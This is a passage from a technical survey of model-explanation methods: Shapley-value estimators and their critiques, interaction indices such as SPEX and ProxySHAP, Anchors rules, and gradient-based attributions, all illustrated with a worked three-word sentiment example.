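OddSHAP had the best average rank, although the tree-based method was slightly more accurate on the text and image networks. OddSHAP needs more than ten queries per component to include interactions; otherwise, it returns the tree-based method's values.

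All these methods choose their masks without using the outputs so far. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses those outputs to decide what to query next. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the output for each untried mask and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. It then queries the pair of opposite masks that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. On tasks with 13 to 111 components, it had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 queries, and it sometimes matched OddSHAP with about half as many queries. On a few tasks with 20 components or fewer, it came second or third.

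Choosing the masks takes less than a minute for 1,024 queries, but about 15 minutes for 8,192 on the larger tasks. Rundel and colleagues calculate that the method is worthwhile when a query takes a tenth of a second or longer. For a model that takes a hundredth of a second per query, running OddSHAP with more queries is faster.

Many users will not need this accuracy. In the tests by Witter and colleagues, KernelSHAP's typical error was already about 3% of the overall size of the attributions, and Tree MSR's was about 1%. Both errors are small compared with the effect of the removal rule, which moved half of the prediction from one column to the other in the income and tax example.

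### When the question is a different one

A precise estimate of a Shapley value is of little use if the value doesn't measure what people want to know. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues find faults in both the interventional and the conditional rule, and also argue that Shapley values don't suit what people want explanations for.

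The running example shows one such mismatch. Deleting "good" raises the score from −2 to −1, but a writer who wants a better score might keep the word because its Shapley value is +1.5. That value averages over texts the writer is not considering, such as "good" alone. To find the effect of one particular change, the analyst should make that change and query the model.

The axioms are also open to question. Linearity is natural when a forest averages the probabilities from its trees and the analyst explains the probability. If the analyst explains the log-odds instead, the forest's output is no longer the average of the trees' outputs, so the axiom doesn't determine how to combine their explanations. Efficiency requires the method to divide every joint effect among individual components, even when it would be most informative to report that two words act together.

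### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) make a more radical objection, based on formal logic, in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. A set of features is sufficient if their values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, and minimal if no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Marques-Silva and Huang argue that a measure of importance should not rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

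Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a model with two yes-or-no features in which the Shapley value does exactly that:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The task is to explain the output in the top row. The first feature determines this output, because the output is 1 whenever that feature is 1. The second feature is irrelevant.

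We can calculate the Shapley values by treating the four rows as equally likely and averaging the output over any unknown features. The average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only the first is known, 1.25 when only the second is known, and 1 when both are. Learning the first feature before the second raises the average from 0.75 to 1, and learning it after the second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. These effects cancel, so the first feature's Shapley value is zero. Learning the second feature adds 0.5 if it comes before the first and nothing if it comes after, so its Shapley value is the mean of the two, 0.25. This is the whole difference between the prediction and the average output, even though the second feature is irrelevant.

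Because the features are independent, the interventional and conditional rules agree, so switching between them would not help. The problem also occurs with ordinary output values. Marques-Silva and Huang describe a decision tree with four yes-or-no features that outputs only 0 or 1. Three of the features together guarantee the prediction and have Shapley values of −0.1198 each, while the irrelevant fourth has 0.1719, the largest in absolute size. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant feature can have the largest score with any number of features from four upwards.

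Marques-Silva and Huang measured how often this happens by checking all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature ranked first for at least one input. Counted by individual predictions, the figures are about 10% and 0.16%. Trained models are not a random sample of all possible functions, so neither count shows how often the problem occurs in practice.

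Marques-Silva and Huang also report little or no correlation between exact Shapley values and the output of the SHAP software. Their exact values are averages over all possible inputs, weighted equally, so software that fills in absent features from a sample of real records would be estimating something else. Their finding therefore need not contradict the errors of a few per cent in the estimator tests, which compared each estimate with the exact answer for the same value function.

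### Replies and repairs

The Shapley value breaks none of its own axioms here. The dummy axiom gives zero only to a feature that has no effect in any set, and in the two-feature model the second feature raises the average output from 0.75 to 1.25 when the first is unknown. Logical relevance concerns what guarantees the output, whereas the Shapley value concerns how the output came to differ from the average. However, this does not help a user who reads a score of zero as "this feature did not matter".

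In 2023 the critics called the whole concept of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed, but they have since narrowed their objection. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) argues that only the value function is at fault. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes a replacement value function based on sufficiency. In its simplest form, *v*(*S*) is 1 if the features in *S* guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature model, a set is sufficient only if it contains the first feature, so the Shapley values are 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. In the four-feature tree, the three relevant features get a third each and the irrelevant one gets 0.

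However, the new value function discards a lot of information. In the running example, a text has a negative score exactly when it contains "not". So if the prediction to explain is "negative", "not" gets 1 and the other words get 0, and the explanation no longer shows that "good" is praise. If the prediction is the exact score of −2, only the full phrase guarantees it, so each word gets 1/3.

Sufficiency is also hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Any measure that reliably separates relevant from irrelevant features is at least as hard to compute. An analyst who can only query the model must also try every combination of the other features to prove a guarantee.

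It takes less computation to keep the averaging but replace each output with 1 if it matches the prediction and 0 if it does not. This corrects the Shapley values for the two-feature model, which become 0.5 and 0. It does not help with the four-feature tree, which already outputs only 0 or 1. There, the change just reverses the sign of every Shapley value, so the irrelevant feature still ranks first.

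Users of the ordinary Shapley value can at least detect the cancellation in the two-feature model. Permutation sampling records a component's effect in each order before averaging, so the software can report the spread of those effects without further queries. Users can then easily tell whether a value of zero is the average of +0.25 and −0.25 or the component's effect was zero in every order.

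## Components that act together: interactions and rules

The Shapley value of "good" in "acting not good" is +1.5, but adding "good" raises the score by 4 or 5 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 1 or 2 when "not" is present. A single number per component cannot show this dependence on "not". Some methods therefore report separate numbers for joint effects. Others state a rule instead, such as "if the text contains 'not', the score is negative".

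### The score as an exact sum

The joint terms that the Shapley values divide can be written as a formula, which reproduces all eight scores in the table:

v = −1·not + 4·good − 6·not·good + 1·good·acting

Each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. For example, "Acting good" scores 4 + 1 = 5, and the full phrase scores −1 + 4 − 6 + 1 = −2.

To find the terms, start with the smallest texts and work upwards, each time recording what the smaller groups leave unexplained. The empty text scores 0, so there is no constant. "Not" scores −1, "good" 4 and "acting" 0, which gives the terms for single words. "Not good" scores −3, but its two words account for −1 + 4 = 3, so the pair's term is −6. "Acting good" scores 5 and its words account for 4, which leaves 1. "Acting not" leaves nothing, and neither does the full phrase. The same calculation as a formula is:

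m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

The sum runs over all subsets *T* of *S*, including the empty set and *S* itself. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) calls this the Möbius transform. It works for any value function, and because it turns 2^*M* outputs into 2^*M* terms, it neither adds nor loses information. It helps a reader only if most of the terms are close to zero.

Shapley values split each interaction equally among the columns involved, so a column's share of an interaction can cancel its own effect and hide it completely. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, give the example of a model *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2*x*₁*x*₂, whose two columns have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3. For a person with the values 1 and −0.7, the first column's Shapley value is zero under the interventional rule, because its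 own effect is +0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4. The same cancellation explains why the decisive feature in Létoffé and colleagues' two-feature model has a Shapley value of zero. Its own term is +0.25, and its half of the −0.5 joint term is −0.25.

### Reporting joint effects separately

An interaction index assigns a number to every group of components up to a chosen size. The Shapley interaction index, the oldest in common use, measures a pair's interaction once for every set of other components that could be present, and averages the results. For "not" and "good", the interaction is −6 whether or not "acting" is present, so the index is −6. For "good" and "acting", it is +1. Single words keep their Shapley values of −4, +1.5 and +0.5.

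These five numbers add up to −7, but the phrase scores −2. The index counts the −6 twice, once for the pair and again in the shares of the two words, so its values are not a division of the prediction.

Tsai and colleagues propose an index, Faith-Shap, that avoids the double counting. It extends the regression behind KernelSHAP by adding terms for larger groups to the fitted formula, which must still match the model's output exactly on the empty and full inputs. With single words only, it gives the Shapley values. When pairs are allowed, it gives −1 for "not", 4 for "good", −6 for "not good" and 1 for "acting good", as in the exact formula. Tsai and colleagues point out that many indices satisfy the natural extensions of the four Shapley axioms to groups. Of these, only Faith-Shap is also the best fit of this kind.

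The indices differ more when the model has interactions larger than the groups in the report. Suppose again that the full phrase scores −5 and the other seven scores stay the same, which adds a three-way term of −3. An explanation limited to pairs has to put that −3 somewhere:

| Index | not | good | acting | not, good | good, acting | not, acting | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | −5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −7.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −14.5 |
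| Shapley–Taylor | −1 | 4 | 0 | −7 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −7.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −5 |

The Shapley–Taylor index keeps the single-word terms unchanged and divides the −3 among the pairs. Tsai and colleagues object that it favours the largest permitted groups too heavily. But its 4 for "good" is the score of "good" alone, whereas Faith-Shap's 4.5 is not the score of any text in the table. The pair "good, acting" has an exact term of +1, but its value is negative under two of the indices and zero under the third. A reader therefore needs to know both the index and the largest permitted group size before interpreting even the sign of an interaction.

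### Too many groups to list

With 20 components there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, which a computer can easily handle. With 100 components there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five. With 1,000 components there are about 8 trillion groups of five. An index that scores every group soon becomes impractical. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) note in *SPEX* that earlier benchmarks for interactions stopped at about 20 components.

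Larger inputs are manageable only if few interactions matter. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) describes conditions under which this is true, including that the model does not rely on very large groups and that its average output falls steadily as more of the input is removed. Tests on language models support the assumption. For example, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that a small fraction of interactions are large and the vast majority are close to zero. The remaining problem is to find the large interactions without calculating all the others.

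### SPEX: masks that identify the groups

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, uses a different expansion of the value function, the Fourier transform:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T)

Here the sum runs over all groups *T*, and each group has a coefficient *F*(*T*). The group adds its coefficient if an even number of its members are present and subtracts it if the number is odd. For "acting not good", the constant is 0.25, the average of the eight scores, and the other non-zero coefficients are:

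| Group | Coefficient | Share of the variation in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| not | 2 | 57.7% |
| not, good | −1.5 | 32.4% |
| good | −0.75 | 8.1% |
| acting | −0.25 | 0.9% |
| good, acting | 0.25 | 0.9% |

Each share is a squared coefficient divided by the sum of the squared coefficients. The three single words together account for 67%, the same R² that LIME reached with a very wide kernel. Adding the pair "not, good" raises this to 99%, and interaction methods are meant to find gains of this kind.

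Fourier coefficients are less intuitive than the terms of the exact sum, but noise affects them less. Calculating a Möbius term for five components means adding and subtracting 32 outputs, so small irregularities in the outputs accumulate. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so these irregularities tend to cancel. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on the Möbius transform failed in practice because of the accumulated noise. Once they have the large Fourier coefficients, they can convert them into Möbius terms, Shapley values or any of the other indices.

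SPEX searches using a technique from telecommunications. It queries the model on small, structured families of masks. Within one family, many groups have indistinguishable effects, so the calculation yields only the sum of their coefficients. If large coefficients are rare, most of these sums contain at most one large coefficient.

The next step is to find which group a large coefficient belongs to. Suppose it belongs to "not, good". If the analyst repeats the queries with the state of "not" reversed in every mask, the coefficient changes sign. The same happens with "good", but not with "acting", so the sign changes identify the members of the group. Reversing one component at a time would take 1,000 repetitions for 1,000 components. SPEX instead reverses many at once, in combinations taken from an error-correcting code, a type of code designed to recover messages sent over noisy channels.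 About 50 combinations are then enough to identify any group of up to five components. After identifying a coefficient, the algorithm subtracts it from the other sums, which may isolate another large coefficient.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two sets of questions about written passages, with inputs of up to about 1,000 components. On long inputs, its R² over random masks was up to 20% higher than that of methods that give each component one number. On short inputs, it roughly matched the best interaction indices, whose running time grew rapidly with length. For one question with 128 sentences of context, the most important three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

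Another test used an altered trolley problem in which the runaway trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. The two occurrences of "trolley" had the most negative Shapley values. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle, which the researchers treat as a possibility. Rewriting the puzzle with a different vehicle and a button would test this directly.

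### ProxySPEX: let decision trees find the interactions

SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for an input with 100 components. The query count grows only with the logarithm of the number of components, so 1,000 components need about 50% more, but even 20,000 queries take a lot of compute with a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the count by also using the fact that when a large group has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too.

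They measured this with 20 inputs from each of two tasks, sentiment analysis and image captioning. For each group whose coefficient was among the largest, they removed one member at a time and checked whether the smaller group's coefficient was also among the largest. It was in more than 80% of cases. In "acting not good" the figure is 100%, because the single words in both pairs have coefficients of their own.

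Part of this regularity comes from the Fourier transform. The term −6·not·good has an effect only when both words are present, but in Fourier form it contributes 1.5 to the coefficient of "not", 1.5 to that of "good" and −1.5 to that of the pair. Any isolated joint effect of this type will therefore look as if it builds on effects of fewer words. The finding is still useful for the search, but it doesn't show that each word in an important group matters on its own.

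ProxySPEX works in four steps:

1. Draw random masks, query the model on each and record the outputs. For *n* components, the tests used between 2·*n*·log₂(*n*) and 8·*n*·log₂(*n*) masks, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 components.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. This method adds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly and keep the largest. About 200 were enough to preserve the fit in the two tasks that the researchers examined.
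4. Optionally, re-estimate those coefficients by regression on the recorded outputs, if cross-validation shows that this helps.

Trees suit the task because an interaction appears in them as a difference between branches. Suppose a tree splits first on whether "good" is present and then on whether "not" is. With "acting" left out, adding "not" changes the score by −1 in the branch without "good" (from 0 to −1) and by −7 in the branch with it (from 4 to −3). The difference, −6, is the interaction. Fitting the tree reveals this interaction without anyone having to list the pairs in advance.

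The researchers compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with sparse linear attribution by the Lasso, the method behind ContextCite, on four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Components | Number per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Classify film reviews | Words | 256–512 |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions from several articles | Sentences | 64–128 |
| DROP | Answer questions that require counting or arithmetic | Words | 256–512 |
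| MS-COCO | Match photographs with captions | Image patches and words | 60–85 |

The experiments used a DistilBERT classifier for the reviews, Llama models for the questions and CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text, for the captions. (The main text and the appendix name different Llama models.) On average, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than the Lasso's, depending on the number of masks. The Lasso stopped improving as the number of masks grew, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. ProxySPEX matched the fit of SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. The saving in total time was smaller, about threefold for the reviews and fivefold for the captions, because fitting the trees also takes time.

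Butler and colleagues tested the fit on masks they had not used for training, so the improvement does not come merely from a more flexible formula. But each mask removes about half of the input, and a model may behave differently on half a film review than on the whole. In a second test, the researchers started from the complete input, used each explanation to choose the components whose removal should change the output most, and removed them. The output changes were over 20% larger with ProxySPEX than with the Lasso.

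The method fails when a group of components interacts but its subgroups do not. The researchers built an artificial function from ten groups of five components, in which each group had a Fourier coefficient but its subgroups had none. The trees fitted this function poorly. Users can detect this failure by checking the trees' predictions on fresh masks before reading interactions from the trees.

Some questions can be answered without modeling interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear method located the attention heads a model uses for mathematics about as well as ProxySPEX did, with fewer queries.

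### Exact interactions from larger trees

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which aims to remove two weaknesses of ProxySPEX. Extracting Fourier coefficients in ProxySPEX can take exponentially more time as the trees get deeper, and the result describes the trees even where they differ from the model. ProxySHAP also starts by fitting boosted trees to masked outputs, but it calculates the interactions leaf by leaf.

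Each leaf of a tree is a condition with a value attached. One leaf for the running example might be "good present, not and acting absent: 4". Written as a product, this is 4·good·(1 − not)·(1 − acting), which multiplies out to:

4·good − 4·not·good − 4·good·acting + 4·not·good·acting

Adding up the terms from all the leaves gives the exact expansion of the tree. ProxySHAP uses a closed formula for each leaf's contribution to an interaction, so the time to compute one interaction grows linearly with the size of the trees. If two components never occur on the same path from root to leaf, their interaction is zero and the program can skip it.

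ProxySHAP can correct for errors in the trees by estimating the interactions in the part of the output that the trees miss, as Tree MSR does for single components. Thies and colleagues show that this correction often makes the estimates worse. For groups of up to *k* components among *n*, the noise it adds can grow with *n*^(*k*−1) divided by the number of queries. For triples among 100 components, the analyst would need far more than 10,000 queries to keep this noise small. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 components.

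Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX with few queries and lower errors than KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, with many. It also ran on inputs with more than 1,000 components. In many of the tabular tests the explained model was a set of boosted trees, which favours a tree-based method like ProxySHAP, but ProxySHAP kept its advantage on transformers and graph networks. Tuning the trees' settings improved the results considerably but took much longer. Thies and colleagues also found standard settings that needed less computation and worked about as well with small and medium numbers of queries.

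### Can anyone read the result?

A list of 200 interactions can closely reproduce a model's outputs and still be of little use to a reader. Both SPEX papers acknowledge that interactions are harder to interpret than single attributions. The sign of an interaction alone can help, though. For a photograph of a dog playing with a basketball, SPEX found a positive interaction between the dog and the ball, meaning that together they supported the model's answer more than the sum of their separate effects. Parts of the dog had negative interactions with each other, because once one part is visible, another adds little.

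In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) say that researchers still find complex interactions between words hard to interpret. Their assessment carries weight because Bin Yu helped develop SPEX. The agreement with human annotators is also weaker evidence than it seems, since the annotations list the relevant passages but not how they combine. SPEX has been tested on only a handful of datasets, and nobody has shown that acting on its output improves a model.

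Sanchez and Yu contrast it with iterative random forests, another of Yu's methods, which looks for variables that repeatedly appear together on paths through many trees. In a study of heart disease, laboratory experiments on cells confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions that a version of the method suggested. An interaction is easier to test in a single prediction, because the analyst can remove its two members separately and together and compare the four outputs, including the original.

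A method can also make joint effects readable by presenting a few combinations of values as alternative reasons. A bank's model might reject an applicant because of low income together with high debt, or because of an unstable employment history, and a ranking of single columns would mix the two reasons. *ProToMEx* (Georgara, Valoor and Ramchurn, 2026) uses the model to label many artificial inputs and converts each into a "document" whose words are ranges of values and the predicted class. A topic model, a statistical method for finding words that tend to occur together, then extracts recurring combinations, called topics. To explain a new prediction, the method lists the topics that fit it. After this preparation, it produces explanations about 30 to 40 times as fast as SHAP and LIME. However, a topic shows only which values tend to accompany a class, whereas an interaction measures how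 the output changes when the values appear together.

### Anchors: conditions that hold a prediction in place

A rule answers a different question from an attribution. It states which components are enough to keep the prediction the same, whatever happens to the rest. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a condition that holds for the input and keeps the model's prediction unchanged with high probability, usually at least 95%. Two numbers describe it:

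- Precision is the share of masked inputs meeting the condition for which the model gives the original prediction.
- Coverage is the share of all masked inputs that meet the condition.

In the running example, the prediction to keep is "negative". All four texts that contain "not" have negative scores, so the rule "contains 'not'" has a precision of 100%. It applies to four of the eight texts, so its coverage is 50%. "Contains 'good'" has the same coverage, but only two of its four texts have negative scores. "Contains 'not' and 'good'" also has a precision of 100% but covers only two texts, so the shorter rule "contains 'not'" is better.

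The rule is easy to apply to a new text, and it clearly covers only texts that contain "not". It leaves out a lot, including that "good" on its own is praise, and it explains only the sign of the score.

As with attributions, the explanation depends on the removal rule. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replace absent words with similar words of the same type instead of deleting them. Suppose "bad" can replace "good" and "acting not bad" scores +1, as in the earlier example of generative filling. Then "not" no longer guarantees a negative score, and the anchor must also include "good". This fits their results for a neural network trained on reviews, where the anchors were "not good" for a negative prediction and "not bad" for a positive one.

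### Searching for a short rule

The number of possible rules doubles with each component, so the algorithm builds them up gradually:

1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Extend each current rule by one condition that is true of the input.
3. Estimate the precision of the extended rules by querying the model on inputs that satisfy them. Send most of the queries to the rules that are hardest to separate from their rivals.
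4. Keep the best ten rules and repeat from step 2.
5. Among the rules whose precision is above the threshold with high confidence, return the one with the greatest coverage.

In the example, the empty rule, "good" and "acting" each have a precision of 50%, while "not" reaches 100% in the first round. Keeping ten rules instead of one protects the search against an early mistake. Most explanations in the paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes. *A Sea of Words* (2022) notes that the default software looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the greatest coverage, because coverage can take a lot of computation and short rules tend to cover more. *MAnchors* (2025) describes a way to speed up the search by reusing rules found for earlier inputs.

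Anchors can reveal faults that a ranking might hide. Given a photograph of a dog and the question "What animal is featured in this picture?", a model returned "dog". The anchor was the single word "What". The model also returned "dog" for "What floor is featured in this picture?" and for a nonsensical question about a toenail and a flowchart.

The researchers also tested the rules on new cases, using three tabular datasets and three types of model. The anchors' precision on new rows was between 93% and 100%, while a simulated user who applied LIME's linear formulas to every new row was right in 66% to 81% of cases. But an anchor applied to only 1% to 29% of rows on average, depending on the dataset and model. In a study with 26 students, those who saw one anchor for an income model predicted its behaviour with 100% precision, compared with 68% for those who saw one LIME explanation. With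 the anchor, however, they made predictions for only 43% of cases, compared with 89% with LIME. After two explanations, the difference in precision had disappeared for the income dataset, but not for one on reoffending.

Anchors become long when a prediction is close to the model's decision boundary. One man in the income data had a 57% predicted chance of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor needed nine conditions, including his country, race, age range and occupation. Almost any change would have reversed the prediction, so no short rule existed. In such cases, a list of attributions is more informative. Two anchors with different predictions can also apply to the same new input, because each allows some exceptions.

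### Rules with a proof

A rule with 95% precision can have many exceptions. If a text has 20 words and the rule fixes one of them, 524,288 masked texts satisfy the rule, and more than 26,000 of these could have a different prediction. A sufficient reason, the kind of set that Marques-Silva and Huang use to define relevance, has no exceptions.

Proving that a rule always holds takes far more queries than estimating its precision. If an anchor's true precision were below 95%, the chance that 59 random inputs in a row would all keep the prediction would be less than 5%, so a few dozen queries give fair confidence. To prove the rule by queries alone, the analyst would have to try all 524,288 texts. For a column of continuous numbers, no finite list of queries can prove the rule without further assumptions about the model.

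Proving that a rule guarantees a prediction can take much less computation when the analyst has access to the model's structure. For a decision tree, the analyst only has to check that every leaf an input satisfying the rule could reach gives the same prediction. For a linear model, a single calculation is enough, with every free component set to the value least favourable to the prediction. Large neural networks have no shortcut that works in every case. Once a rule is proved, the analyst can shorten it by dropping conditions one at a time and restoring any that turn out to be necessary. For example, "acting not good" can lose "acting" and then "good", but not "not". No condition can be dropped from the final rule, though a different order might have led to a shorter one.

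A proof that a rule guarantees the prediction must also cover inputs that could never occur. If one impossible combination of income and tax would change the prediction, the rule needs an extra condition to exclude it. An anchor tested on realistic records could omit that condition. The shorter rule may be the better explanation for a lender who wants to know how the model treats real applicants, but someone checking a safety limit has reason to insist on a proof. Sampling is still useful before attempting a proof, because a single counterexample disproves the rule.

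## Methods that use the model's internals, and how they compare

Proving that a rule holds and computing attributions both take far less work when the analyst can see how the model is built. Neural networks learn by calculating how their output responds to every number inside them, and the same calculation can score every part of an input in a single run. Decision trees allow a different shortcut, but both shortcuts require access to the model itself, which companies that sell predictions through an interface rarely give.

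### Gradients

A gradient, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes as one input number changes and the others stay fixed. One forward pass through a network computes the output, and one backward pass then computes the gradients for all the inputs, however many there are.

Because a gradient is a rate, it depends on the units of the input. Suppose a credit model adds 0.01 points for each euro of monthly income and subtracts 5 points for each existing loan. The gradients are 0.01 and −5, the effects of one more euro and one more loan, so the loans look far more important. A method called gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the input's value. For an applicant with a monthly income of 3,000 euros and two loans, this gives 30 and −10, which are the contributions of income and loans compared with values of zero. Income now ranks first.

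The multiplication also makes the method usable for text. A network represents each word as several hundred numbers, and multiplying each number by its gradient and adding up the products gives one attribution per word.

Neither the gradient nor gradient × input works where the output has levelled off. If the predicted risk rises by 0.1 with each missed payment but stops rising after the third, the gradient for someone with six missed payments is zero. Gradient × input is also zero, although the missed payments added 0.3 to the risk. Sarpong and Commey call this gradient saturation.

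Gradients can also change erratically between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad addresses this by adding random noise to many copies of the input and averaging their gradients. Sarpong and Commey show that this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, but only if the gradients are averaged with their signs rather than as absolute values.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, handles saturation by measuring the gradient at many points between a reference input *r* and the actual input *x*:

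IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + α·(x − r)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the reference to *x*. In the missed-payments example, a reference of zero gives an average gradient of 0.05, because the risk rises over only half of the line. Multiplying by six gives the correct 0.3. The attributions always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r*), because the slopes along a line add up to the total change.

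To apply the method to "acting not good", let each word in the exact formula for its scores take any value between 0 and 1:

v = −not + 4·good − 6·not·good + good·acting

The three gradients are then:

- for "not": −1 − 6·good
- for "good": 4 − 6·not + acting
- for "acting": good

With all words at 1, the gradients are −7, −1 and +1. With all words at α, they are −1 − 6α, 4 − 5α and α. Averaging these over α from 0 to 1 gives −4, +1.5 and +0.5, which are the Shapley values. The averages equal the Shapley values for any formula of this kind, because the gradient of a joint term for *k* words averages to 1/*k* of the term's size for each word.

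Several results from earlier sections are gradients of this one formula at different points:

| Where the gradient is measured | not | good | acting | Same result as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words at 1 | −7 | −1 | +1 | Removing one word at a time |
| All words at 0.73 | −5.39 | +0.34 | +0.73 | LIME with σ = 1 |
| All words at 0.5 | −4 | +1.5 | +0.5 | LIME with a very wide kernel |
| All words at 0 | −1 | +4 | 0 | Adding one word to the empty text |
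| Average from 0 to 1 | −4 | +1.5 | +0.5 | Shapley values |

This is because the formula's value at, say, 0.73 is the average score when each word is present with probability 0.73. Game theorists call this construction Owen's multilinear extension.

The methods may agree less closely on a real network, because the eight scores do not determine how it behaves when a word is partly present. Suppose its formula contained −6·not²·good instead of −6·not·good. All eight scores would be the same, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, and so would the Shapley values and LIME's attributions. But the gradient for "not" at the full phrase would be −13 instead of −7, and Integrated Gradients would give −5, +2.5 and +0.5. Methods that only remove whole words cannot detect this difference. It is debatable whether the difference matters for text, because halving the numbers that represent "not" gives numbers that do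 not represent any word, whereas a picture at half brightness is a possible input.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, usually between 20 and 300 according to Sarpong and Commey. With 20 steps at α = 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, the attributions for the phrase are −4.15, +1.375 and +0.525. They add up to −2.25 instead of −2, and a gap like this is a sign that more steps are needed.

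The choice of reference matters as much as the choice of removal rule. If the reference is the single word "good" instead of the empty text, the attributions become −7 for "not", 0 for "good" and +1 for "acting". They add up to the change from 4 to −2, and "good" gets 0 because it is already in the reference. Likewise, when the reference for an image network is a black image, every black pixel gets zero attribution, even if the picture shows a black dog. One remedy, Expected Gradients, averages the attributions over references drawn from the data.

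### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the units in the layer below, then divides each unit's share in the same way until it reaches the input. The basic rule is:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢ·wᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖ·wₖⱼ ] · Rⱼ

Here *a* is a unit's activation, *w* is the weight of a connection, and *R* is the relevance assigned to a unit. If two units feed +6 and −1 into a third whose relevance is 5, their relevances are 6 and −1. The total relevance is the same in every layer, so the input's attributions add up to the output.

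The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it divides by their sum. If the contributions are +6 and −5.9 and the relevance is 1, the shares are 60 and −59. One variant adds a small constant to the denominator, and another favours positive contributions. Practitioners often use different rules in different layers, so they have more choices to report. The basic rule is equivalent to gradient × input for a network of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) without constant terms.

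LRP needs further rules for transformers, the networks behind most language models. In an attention layer, each position takes a weighted sum of vectors from other positions. Both the weights and the vectors depend on the input, so LRP has to divide relevance between two quantities that the layer multiplies together. The analyst can treat the weights as fixed and pass all the relevance to the vectors, or give each factor half, which is how the Shapley value divides the joint term of "not" and "good". Chefer, Gur and Wolf combined relevance rules with the gradients of the attention weights, which *Learning to Explain* (2026) describes as a bridge between the two families. AttnLRP, from 2024, divides the prediction into additive contributions across the attention and feed-forward blocks.

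DeepLIFT also works backwards through the network, but compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input. It replaces the gradient with the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input. For the six missed payments this ratio is 0.3/6 = 0.05, so the contribution is again 6 × 0.05 = 0.3. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients needs many. The two methods can give different results in a deep network because DeepLIFT multiplies the average slopes of successive units, while Integrated Gradients averages the product of their slopes. Sarpong and Commey warn that the methods are no longer closely related in networks with attention.

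### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM explains image networks at their last convolutional layer, where the network has reduced the picture to a coarse grid. Each channel of that layer is a map *A*ₖ showing where the network found some pattern. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient over the grid, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

wₖ = average of ∂f/∂Aₖ over all positions

L = max(0, Σ wₖ·Aₖ)

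Software then enlarges the result to the size of the picture. MobileNet, a small image network, reduces a picture of 224 × 224 pixels to a grid of 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. The map shows roughly where the supporting evidence is but omits evidence against the class, and its values do not add up to the output.

Averaging the gradients can also hide evidence. If a channel supports the class on the left of the picture and counts equally against it on the right, its average gradient is zero and Grad-CAM gives the channel zero weight. HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying the gradient and the activation at each position before adding up the channels.

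### TreeSHAP: exact Shapley values from the leaves

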